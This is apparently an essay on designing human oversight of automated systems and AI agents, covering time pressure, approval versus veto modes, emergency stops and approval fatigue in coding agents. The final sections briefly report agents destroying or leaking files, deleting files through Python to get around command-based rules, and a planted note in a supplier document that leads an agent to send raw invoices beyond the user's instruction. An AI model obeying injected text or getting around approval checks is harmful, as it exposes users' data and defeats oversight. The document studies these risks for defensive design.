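The second experiment, which gives the cleaner comparison, found no significant difference between seeing the advice before and after answering when there was no timer. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle but followed 59% of the poor recommendations, compared with 44% for those who answered first. The two groups scored about the same.

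Which arrangement is better depends on how serious a mistake is. At those speeds, someone who sees the advice first gets through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points, while someone who answers first gets through 22 and earns about 17. Showing the advice first is therefore better if the aim is to treat as many aliens as possible. It is worse if the person is there to catch the machine's mistakes, though the similar scores per puzzle don't show this.

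Average accuracy can hide other changes too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received a recommendation decided in 29 seconds on average, while those with the slowest form of help took 49. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but the recommendation led people to answer yes on less evidence than a control group required.

The results of the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues were less clear because people who had worked under a time limit carried on in much the same way after the limit ended. This is also a practical concern, since an operator who spends most of a shift on urgent alerts may not slow down for one that allows a full minute.

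Later experiments partly support this. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Accuracy fell slightly when people earned a bonus only for answering correctly within 30 seconds. Those who also read an AI-written explanation became worse at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The visible countdown led them to answer in only 20 seconds on average, though they had 30 and used about 30 when there was no limit.

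Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested whether answering before seeing AI advice makes a difference when there is no time pressure. Trainee teachers chose a response to a classroom problem and a reason for it. When the advice was misleading, those who had answered first got both parts right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the two groups scored about the same (65% and 66%). Answering first seems to protect people from misleading advice even when they are not rushed. No experiment has yet repeated Swaroop and colleagues' full comparison, with both orders and both levels of time pressure, among professionals doing their own work.

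### If the machine does better alone

In the face-matching experiment, people working with the system were right 78.9% of the time, while the system alone was right 92.3% of the time. Rieger and Manzey also found that people working with the system did worse than the system alone in their search task, at every level of time pressure. These results raise the hardest objection to human oversight under time pressure, which is that there may be no reason to keep a reviewer if review lowers accuracy.

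A little algebra shows how much a reviewer has to achieve. Suppose the machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *p*. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person corrects in time, and let *f* be the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. Then

joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

and the pair does better than the machine alone only if

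*c*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

If a machine is right 92.3% of the time, the reviewer must be at least 12 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one for overrides not to reduce accuracy. The published counts imply that participants in the face-matching experiment rejected about 26% of the system's wrong verdicts and 17% of its right ones, a ratio of about 1.6. For a machine that is right 99% of the time, the required ratio is 99, so the objection gets stronger as machines improve.

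One reason people override good advice may be concern about their image. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that participants made to worry about their image followed AI advice 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the advice was 85% accurate, and when they overrode it, their own answers were right about 25% of the time.

Reviewers do not always lower accuracy, however. In the alien experiments, participants averaged above the AI's 70% whenever they had advice throughout, even under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues found that the half who were less inclined to follow poor advice scored clearly higher than both the AI and unaided people, while the other half generally did not outscore the AI. The AI in these experiments was weak, and the screen showed everything participants needed to check its answer.

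Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, came close to the break-even point with a much more accurate AI, which was right 92.5% of the time. Their participants had no time limit. They were right about 92.3% of the time when they saw the AI's verdict together with the faces, and 93.17% of the time when they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The second result's lead over the AI is too small to prove much, but it contrasts with the 13-point loss in the timed experiment. The tasks also differed, so the extra time may explain only part of the difference between the experiments.

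In the second arrangement, the person's first answer was the same as the AI's wrong answer on about a quarter of the AI's errors, so no disagreement appeared and nobody looked again.

Accuracy also weights every mistake equally, which is often wrong for oversight. In the face-matching experiment, participants wrongly overrode the system about 7.6 times for each error they corrected. If a missed machine error did ten times as much harm as a needless override, the reviewers would still reduce total harm. For a drone, holding fire for another minute may do little harm compared with hitting an ambulance, which is irreversible. At a border, it is less clear which mistake is worse, because a wrong override can detain a traveller or admit an impostor.

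Defenders of human review also argue that people notice errors the machine cannot detect in its own output. This depends on people and machines failing on different cases, and there is evidence that they do. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which researchers statistically combined the separate judgements of one trained facial examiner and an algorithm, and the combination made no errors. The benefit came from independent judgements, and people lose that independence when they see the machine's answer first.

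The experiments test this argument only in part. Hua and colleagues used a real network that had matched every pair correctly, then created errors by reversing its verdict on pairs it had scored close to its threshold. A working system could have flagged those pairs as uncertain. The study did not include errors that the machine makes confidently but a person with time to look would see at once.

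People may also cope better when the machine is given unfamiliar input. The pathology experiment offers some evidence. Its AI was trained on one set of breast-cancer images and then used on others, including images of bowel cancer. It did well on about half and made large errors on many of the rest. The professionals gave its poorer estimates less weight, but those estimates still influenced their answers. Because the images were routine for the pathologists, the experiment shows how people handle input that is unfamiliar to the machine, but not situations that are also new to them.

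These experiments cannot test two further arguments for keeping a person. The first is that some decisions depend on values, such as how much risk to civilians a target justifies. Every task here had an answer key, including the classroom problems, where a panel of experts wrote the key. The second is that somebody must be responsible for the outcome. That may be a good reason to keep a person, but not one who has no time to judge and who, on the account by Sterz and colleagues, would not be morally responsible anyway. Personal liability does not make up for poor judgement either. When Haduong and Smith charged participants in another condition for wrong answers, those participants spent 40% longer on their first judgement, but their accuracy barely changed.

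### Time to judge and time to click

A designer who wants the person to act as a check has to provide time for independent judgement, which matters much more than time to press the button. Participants in the face-matching experiment had unlimited time to respond, but their first answers still suffered because they had only two seconds to look. According to Swaroop and colleagues, earlier work by Cao and colleagues found that cutting the time to reconsider after seeing advice usually made people rely on it less, probably because they stayed with the answer they already had. In that work, cutting the time for the first look had no consistent effect on reliance.

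The response window must therefore leave enough time to examine the evidence unaided. Designers can measure this time by having people do the task without the machine at several viewing times and finding where their accuracy levels off. If the drone operator needs 15 seconds to identify a vehicle unaided and has 22 left after noticing the alert, the other seven must cover reading the machine's answer, resolving any conflict and acting. If the window leaves only five seconds for looking, the operator can still press the button, but their agreement adds little to the software's output.

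The order of the display matters for the same reason. An operator who sees a red box marked "hostile" before seeing the image has already lost some independence. One remedy is to require the operator's own answer before showing the machine's, but this adds friction, which has its own drawbacks. At a minimum, the evidence should stay on the screen after the machine's answer appears, so that an operator who disagrees can look again.

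More time does not guarantee better judgement. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice and also more right advice. This is a correlation, and harder cases may have taken longer. But it fits the finding on confidence in the face-matching experiment. Time can make people more independent of the machine without making them better at telling when it is wrong. To do that, they also need the skill to do the task and evidence that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

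## Approving, vetoing and stopping a machine's actions

Even an operator with enough time to judge will sometimes answer too late because another alert came first or the image was hard to read. If no answer arrives in time, the machine acts in veto mode but not in approval mode. The two modes can look almost identical on screen, with the same picture, buttons and countdown.

### One late answer in both modes

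Suppose a drone in veto mode will fire 30 seconds after its alert, and commands take two seconds to reach it. The operator recognizes that the vehicle in the image is an ambulance and presses "reject" at second 29, but the command arrives at second 31, after the drone has fired. A countdown to the moment of firing would still have shown one second left when the operator pressed the button, so the countdown should end at second 28, the last moment a rejection can work. In approval mode, the late rejection would do no harm because the drone would not fire without approval.

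Now suppose the vehicle is a missile launcher and the operator presses "approve" at second 29. In veto mode, the drone has already fired on time because it didn't need approval. In approval mode, it fires a second late, which hardly matters if the launcher is parked. But if the approval comes two minutes late, an ambulance may have pulled up beside the launcher since the operator last looked. Approvals should therefore expire, or the drone should request approval again when the scene has changed.

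If the operator never answers, each mode fails in a different case.

| The proposed strike is | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The drone holds its fire and may lose the target | The drone fires, as it should |
| Wrong | The drone holds its fire, as it should | The drone hits the wrong target |

A simple calculation shows which default does less harm. Let *p* be the share of unanswered proposals that are right, *M* the cost of missing a right action and *W* the cost of carrying out a wrong one. Silence costs *pM* on average in approval mode and (1 − *p*)*W* in veto mode, so approval mode is the better default if

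*W*/*M* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

If 95% of the unanswered proposals are right, approval mode is justified only if a wrong strike is more than 19 times as harmful as a missed one. Most people would put the ratio much higher for an ambulance. For the ship with a missile approaching, *M* may be large enough to favour veto mode.

The value of *p* has to come from the proposals that go unanswered, which may be worse than average. Operators are more likely to run out of time when images are confusing or scenes are crowded, and the software probably also makes more mistakes then. If *p* is only 80% in those cases, the required ratio falls from 19 to 4. The calculation also ignores how the mode changes the operator's behaviour, which only experiments can show.

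### When the window expires

Designers can choose among more defaults than firing and holding fire.

| When time runs out, the machine | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Waits and asks again | Delay costs little | The opportunity passes, or a late approval relies on old information |
| Cancels the action | It can propose the action again later | It leaves a task half finished |
| Proceeds | Delay is worse than a likely mistake, or the action is easy to undo | Nobody has checked |
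| Hands over to another person | Enough time remains for a second look | The second person starts without context |
| Enters a minimal risk condition | It can neither continue safely nor simply freeze | The stop creates a new hazard |

A short decision window may leave too little time to hand over to a second operator. Suppose each operator needs six seconds to notice an alert and 15 to identify the vehicle. To give a colleague those 21 seconds within a 28-second window, the drone would have to alert the colleague by second 7, one second after the first operator notices the alert. With windows this short, it makes more sense to alert both people at once and decide beforehand whose answer counts if they disagree. Handing over suits slower decisions, such as approving a payment that can wait an hour for an absent manager's deputy.

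Designers of software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending money) often treat a lack of response as a refusal. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes an approval step for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process. If nobody answers in time, the agent either ends the operation or holds it, depending on how the organisation configured the system.

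*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that nobody can approve every step of a long task. It recommends having people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. This also limits repeated approvals, which can wear down people's scrutiny.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent takes safe, reversible actions, such as searches, without asking. It also takes recoverable actions without asking, but tells the user, who can undo them. It must wait for explicit approval before taking irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as deleting data. If the user doesn't respond in time, the guide suggests that the agent ask again, take a safe default action or abort.

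The middle tier is Sheridan and Verplank's level 7, and it only works if the user can undo the action. The guide puts sending an email in this tier, but a user can't undo the disclosure of a confidential figure once the recipient has read it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that asking a person after an irreversible action only notifies them and gives them no control. An agent could instead notify the user and hold each email in an outbox for a minute, so that the user has a known amount of time to veto it.

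### Four drones and a 30-second veto

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2006) compared a veto with lower levels of automation in an experiment where 12 people supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. The participants were students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty military personnel, with an average age of 26. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two 30-minute sessions, which ran about four times as fast as a real strike.

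The drones flew themselves along planned routes. Participants made sure the drones reached each target within its time slot, and they changed the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat, a new target or a system failure. One session had 7 such events and the other had 13, some in clusters of two or three within a minute.

Each participant had one of four kinds of support, so only three people used each kind:

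- Manual: a table of target times and expected arrivals. The person armed and fired every weapon.
- Passive: the same information as a colour-coded timeline. The person still armed and fired.
- Active: the timeline, plus highlighting of periods when the computer expected the person to be overloaded and suggestions for avoiding them. The person still armed and fired.
- Super-active: the timeline, plus automatic arming and firing. A box appeared up to 30 seconds before each of these actions so that the person could veto it.

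Occasionally, a message in a chat window removed a target from the list, but the drones did not act on these messages automatically. To prevent a wrong strike, someone in the veto group had to read the message, remember it and connect it with a box that later appeared beside one of four timelines. Otherwise, the software would fire if the drone was armed and at the planned target within the time slot. The experiment therefore tested a kind of error that people are supposed to be good at catching, one where they have information that the machine lacks.

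Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the sessions with 13 events and one in the sessions with 7 events. The busier sessions offered more chances for this mistake, nominally three per person compared with two. If everyone had encountered all of those chances, the error rates would have been about 19% and 4%, so the extra chances explain only a small part of the difference.

People with the veto did best on questions about the current situation, probably because they had fewer buttons to press and more time to watch. They did no better than the others on questions about what would happen next, which is a serious gap because they have to realise when a drone is about to carry out an outdated order.

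The veto group also destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell see this as possible automation bias, with people content to let the computer fire without checking the updated orders. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the manual group also made more of these errors than the passive and active groups. Automation bias cannot explain the manual group's errors, because people in that group fired every weapon themselves. They may have been too busy to keep up with the chat messages.

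In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), a fuller report on the same experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan found that the veto group did best on several measures and that its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. An overall score would therefore favour the veto even if it led to more strikes on friendly targets. Mitchell and colleagues compare these errors with the record of the American Patriot missile system, which crews often ran in a veto mode. During the Iraq war, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

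Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, but acceptable for tasks such as reconnaissance, where a wrong action does less damage. The calculation about defaults supports this advice, though their data alone would not, since one careless participant in a group of three could have produced the whole difference.

### Why highlighting made people worse

In the busier session, people with the active display scored lower than every other group, including those who had only a table. This was the clearest difference between the groups, and the researchers had expected the active display to help.

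The display marked a bottleneck wherever several drones were due to arm, fire or inspect damage at the same time. It muted the colours of the rest of the timeline and suggested a remedy, such as asking headquarters to postpone one of the strikes. Each suggestion dealt with only one conflict, so following it could create another later in the schedule.

Predictions were quite reliable for the next five minutes but much less so for 10 to 15 minutes ahead. The highlighting looked the same for both. In the quieter session, people took the difference into account, but under pressure they treated all the predicted bottlenecks as equally likely. They tried to fix the whole schedule, neglected what the drones were doing at that moment, and requested more postponements than the other groups. Each request took time to make and gave them another message to look out for.

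The rules of the simulation may have made this worse. Headquarters almost always granted a postponement requested at least 15 minutes ahead and never granted one at the last moment, so people had a reason to deal with distant problems early, when the predictions were least reliable. A display that faded uncertain bottlenecks, or showed only the next five minutes, might have avoided the problem, but the experiment did not test either design.

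### Does approval mode do better?

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment, reported by Ruff and colleagues in 2002, in which people controlling simulated remote vehicles performed clearly better in approval mode than in veto mode or manual control. Cummings and Mitchell report that the approval group also had the best situation awareness, but that a follow-up study found no difference.

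Cummings and Mitchell contrast the 2002 result with their own, in which the group they consider closest to approval mode did worst. That group resembled approval mode only loosely, because its active display suggested changes to the schedule and left all the firing to the person. No group in their experiment used approval mode for weapons, so the result is better evidence about a distracting display than about approval.

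A weakness of approval mode is that a person can approve an action without understanding it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. In each descent, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure.

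Pilots were most likely to miss cases in which the automation did more than they expected. In some aircraft, for instance, entering a new landing runway also deletes the altitude limits the pilots had already set. A pilot who checks only that the runway is right will approve the deletion too. An approval screen should therefore list everything that will change, including side effects.

Approval mode stops the machine from acting when the operator doesn't respond, but not when the operator approves too hastily. Neither mode was consistently better in these experiments, so the best basis for choosing between them is how serious the two kinds of mistake would be.

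### Too early or too late

A person with a veto must also decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied this problem in a proposed air traffic control system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Unlike with the drone's veto, no box would appear when it was time to decide.

The researchers gathered four experienced controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar display and gave them the rules of the future system. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft, which had just reported starting a climb, lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. Nobody could be sure how high it was or where it would go.

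One controller wanted to take command of all the approaching aircraft at once. Others objected that this would cause a "mad scramble" and waste airspace. They considered controlling only the nearest aircraft, but then could not predict what those behind would do. They thought of issuing a warning, but had too little information to make it useful. In the end they agreed on nothing, and one suggested that the pilots could see the silent aircraft better on their own displays.

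Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify disrupting the traffic, but waiting for evidence may leave no time to act on it. Experience may not help much, because a controller who acts early never finds out whether the problem would have resolved itself. The exploratory study had only six participants, but it imposed no strict time limit, so the dilemma did not arise merely from rushing.

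An automatic alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because its designers must choose a threshold, which can also be too low or too high. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine continuously show how hard it is working to keep things under control. If a drone's confidence in a target falls over 20 seconds, for example, it could show the decline as it happens, so that the operator starts looking before the formal alert.

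### Pausing instead of shutting down

People can reasonably act early on weak evidence if acting causes little disruption. An emergency stop is usually very disruptive, because someone has to go through a restart procedure before work can continue. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an emergency stop from an intervention, which changes what the machine does for a limited time or in a single case. During an intervention, the machine stays active in the background, and afterward it resumes normal operation.

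The more a restart costs, the more likely a problem must be before stopping is worthwhile. If *q* is the chance that something is wrong, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, it is worth stopping when *q* is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose an accident on a production line would cost £20,000. If a full restart costs £2,000, a supervisor who considers only money should let the line run until the chance of an accident reaches 10%. If a pause costs £100, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Herrmann notes that people avoid the emergency stop because of restart costs and let a doubtful process continue, or find unofficial workarounds.

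He sorts interventions into six levels according to the mental effort they require. A car that parks itself can illustrate all of them.

| Level | What the person does | Parking example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the machine | The driver halts the car until a group of small children has passed |
| 2 | Takes over for a while | She parks the car herself to keep it off the soil around a tree |
| 3 | Changes a setting for this case | She makes the car turn back farther from the tree |
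| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | She tries a larger distance and watches whether the car still fits the space* |
| 5 | Changes a setting for a future period | She sets a larger distance for next week, when workers will be repairing the kerb* |
| 6 | Influences several connected processes | She delays other self-parking cars to let one out, allowing for the queue this causes* |

*These examples extend Herrmann's own, following his definitions.

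Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, and he has not tested them in experiments. They are still useful for sorting controls by the time available. A driver who sees children behind the car can press a pause button at once, but has no time to work out a new turning distance. The experiments on takeover requests show that even level 2 is slow for someone who was not watching. It would help if the car paused before handing over control, though pausing is safer for a parking car than for one on a motorway.

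Making an intervention temporary also protects against people forgetting to undo it. Some trucks brake automatically when a car gets too close in front, which can cause unwanted braking where cars join a motorway. Some drivers switch the system off at these points and later forget to switch it on again. Herrmann's alternative is a button that suspends the system for a preset time. The system then comes back on and signals that it has done so. If drivers press the button at every junction, the manufacturer should change the system permanently.

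Automatic resumption suits a safety system such as this one, but it could be dangerous for a parking car. If the car starts moving again after 20 seconds and one of the children has stopped to tie a shoe, the driver must press the button again to prevent an accident. The driver then has only a 20-second window to veto each restart. The car should instead wait until the driver confirms that the way is clear. Whether silence counts as approval is a question for restarting a machine as well as for starting it, and the answers can differ.

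A pause button cannot replace the emergency stop, because a paused machine remains powered and relies on software that may have failed to keep it still. Ideally, people would have both controls, clearly different in shape and position, so that nobody hesitates to pause the machine for fear of triggering an expensive shutdown.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine partway through a task can leave things in a worse state than letting it continue. A software agent halted while moving customer records may have already deleted the originals but not finished the copies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions.

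The risk of stopping is most visible in automated driving, where the car normally stops if it can't go on and nobody takes over. It is then supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which the engineering body SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. "Minimal" here means the lowest risk among the options open to the car at that moment. Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that this may still be more risk than anyone should accept, for example when the car is standing in a motorway lane while other traffic approaches at full speed.

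The stopping manoeuvre can cause a crash too. Consider a car that reaches roadworks it can't handle and calls a remote operator, who steers it through by radio. If the connection fails halfway, the car is left in a place its own software was not designed for. It could brake hard in a straight line. Before *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers simulated this on an urban road with another vehicle following, and judged it unsafe under their assumptions.

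At 50 km/h, a driver following one second behind another car has a gap of about 14 metres. If the car ahead brakes and she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she travels about 21 metres before she begins to brake. She needs a gap of at least that length to avoid a collision, assuming both cars brake equally hard.

Cars that stop without hitting anything can still endanger people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. In 2024, several cars in Austin pulled over because of a storm but partly blocked the road, including a ramp.

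These reports prove that safe-looking stops can do harm, and that a car's software can rate a stop as safe for the car without accounting for an ambulance behind it. They don't show how often such stops do harm. They also can't show whether cars should stop less, because nobody files a report when a car stops in a situation its software can't interpret and thereby avoids a crash.

Once the car has stopped, a remote operator may have to decide what it does next. Under European Union rules, a fully automated car may leave the minimal risk condition only after an operator or the car's own checks confirm that the cause is gone. This works like approval mode, except that doing nothing is no longer cautious if the car is in a live lane.

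Kröger and Brettin describe three options for the operator, who can return the car to normal traffic, leave it where it is or have it limp to a better place, such as the hard shoulder. Limping means moving a possibly faulty car among drivers who expect it to stay put. It might swerve into the next lane, or the connection might drop and leave it in a worse position. The operator usually has time to think if the car is on a hard shoulder, but must decide immediately if it has stopped in a motorway lane. The operator also depends mainly on the car's own sensors, which may be what failed. In some cases staying and moving both carry an unacceptable risk, and the operator still has to choose.

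The rules give little guidance on this choice. Kröger and Brettin found detailed requirements for operators' training, but almost nothing about how to get a stranded car moving again, and nothing about what to do if its fault remains. They listed nearly 30 reasons why a car might stop and worked through five of them in small expert workshops. They did not measure how well operators cope, and their risk comparisons are illustrative.

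Their main proposal is to decide before the journey where a car may drive automatically. If it cannot stop acceptably on a stretch of road, it should not drive there automatically, even if it can handle the driving. Alternatively, it could continue slowly to a better stopping place. Brettin and colleagues apply the same rule to remote driving, which they would allow only where the car can reach an adequate stop without the radio link. This would close some roads to automated cars, perhaps including the roadworks where a remote operator is most useful, but the car could wait in an acceptable place if an answer came late or not at all.

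## Adding friction to approvals

An approval step does little good if the person approves without looking. Friction is a step added to an interface to make the person think before acting. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, define it as resistance that encourages reflection, unlike an obstacle, which only makes a system harder to use. Many confirmation boxes are closer to obstacles than to friction in this sense.

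### A second click or a second thought

Suppose a software agent asks a user for permission to delete a folder of old invoices. She has already approved 40 such requests today. When the familiar box appears, she clicks "Allow" without considering whether anyone still needs the invoices.

A second "Are you sure?" box appears after the operator has already decided. It can catch a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, but she will probably agree to it for the same reason she agreed to the first. After enough repetitions, she will click through both out of habit. Cognitive forcing, which is friction that requires reasoning, has to come before the operator decides.

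| Added step | When it interrupts | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second click | After the decision | A slip of the hand | A bad decision |
| Typing the folder's name | Between the decision and the action | The right action on the wrong folder | A bad decision about the right folder |
| Giving one's own answer first | Before the machine's answer appears | Anchoring on the machine's answer | Mistakes that the person and the machine share |
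| Naming a reason the machine may be wrong | Between reading the proposal and accepting it | An assumption nobody had examined | Anything, once the person gives the same stock reason every time |

Asking people to give their own answer first works when they could do the task alone, as with the puzzles that Swaroop and colleagues used. It suits software agents less well, because nobody will write their own 200-line script to compare with the agent's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests instead asking people questions about the proposal, such as which assumption their approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind. It is a position paper and does not test these questions.

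In an influential early experiment on cognitive forcing, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made people wait for an AI system's answer, decide before seeing it, or ask for it. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), forcing reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong output, compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But people often found the most effective methods frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction may therefore reject the version that best reduces overreliance.

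### Questioning an AI's plan

Many AI systems now show a plan before they start a long task, and people can accept a plan as uncritically as any other output. Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on such plans with 214 people in the UK and the United States. Each person reviewed an AI-written plan, and the draft based on it, for five writing tasks such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed their group's extra step, rated the work again and wrote feedback. There were four groups:

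- 60 people only clicked "Proceed".
- 45 people picked a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed there, choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- 50 people picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people answered both questions.

People who answered only the assumptions question overrelied least, and those who answered only the what-if question overrelied most. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore does not establish that either forcing question works better than a click.

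The assumptions question may have done better because it directs people to what a particular step takes for granted, where a planted error could show. The group also had help from an AI model, which had written a list of possible assumptions for each step.

As published, the study's two analyses contradict each other. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the simple comparison, but in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, it had less than half the control group's odds of being accurate. The model also reversed the simple comparison's finding that people were more accurate on plans without errors. Both reversals would make sense if the model's outcome variable had the wrong sign, in which case the model would support the assumptions question.

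Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. People's opinions of a forcing method, favorable or not, are therefore a poor guide to how well it works. In separate interviews, one person complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", which is roughly the effect that friction is intended to have.

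### How approval fatigue sets in

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that follows repeated requests for approval. It is easy to see among users of coding agents because these agents can run hundreds of commands in one session. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use ask for approval while the agent works. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

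*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or being open to attacks that could make them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Six reports involved both problems.

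Uninformative prompts probably make fatigue worse, because people learn that reading them is pointless. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt showed a multi-line script with error checks and included an option to stop further prompts for a whole type of edit. A short command like "python3 setup.py" can be just as obscure, because it looks routine but approving it means approving whatever the file contains.

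The 290 reports cannot show how dangerous automatic approval is compared with manual approval, because people post when something goes wrong and don't report the prompts that made them stop in time. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Most cases also had other causes, such as a mistake by the AI model or a safeguard the agent could bypass.

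Skipping approvals is common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so carelessness may be more common than they suggest.

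Time pressure made review worse. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some code said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result instead. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. But 77% of survey respondents said they looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts. This does not prove fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose better signs of fatigue. Reviewers may be tired if they spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones, or if they miss errors planted to test them. However, an employer could use the same measurements to rate its staff, who might then work to look attentive.

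Some proposed systems learn from a user's past approvals when to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline. A system that treated these approvals as consent would ask least often about the requests people had stopped reading.

### Asking less often

The simplest remedy for too many prompts is to have the person approve a whole plan at the start. This replaces dozens of decisions with one, made before any damage is done. It also lets the person judge the overall approach, which is hard to do from a series of separate commands.

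A plan does not show how the agent will carry it out. A step called "clean up build files" might run a script that also deletes the source code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An agent can also start with a sound plan and depart from it when something fails. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the actions it describes, and the agent should ask again before doing anything else.

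Another approach is to let the agent work on a provisional copy and review the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can undo the changes itself. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still reject the changes.

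On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 approvals per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent succeeded about equally often. No human reviewers took part, so the tests do not show whether a tired user would notice a deleted folder in a long list of changes. Holding back changes cannot protect a password the agent has already read, so YoloFS requires the user's approval before the agent opens files in sensitive places, and denies access if nobody responds in time.

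Risk-tiered approval reserves prompts for dangerous or irreversible actions. This focuses people's attention on the actions they say they already check more carefully. How much it helps depends on how many bad actions the system wrongly classes as safe, because people never see those.

Classifying actions by their commands is unreliable because different commands can have the same effect. A rule that blocks the usual command for deleting a file won't stop an agent from deleting it with a line of Python. Rules that users create while working can also be too broad. Wang and colleagues point out that clicking "always allow" quietly widens what the agent may do, and existing systems have no principled way to narrow it again.

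A series of safe-looking actions can also add up to a harmful one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, so a rule that rates each action separately would probably allow the request.

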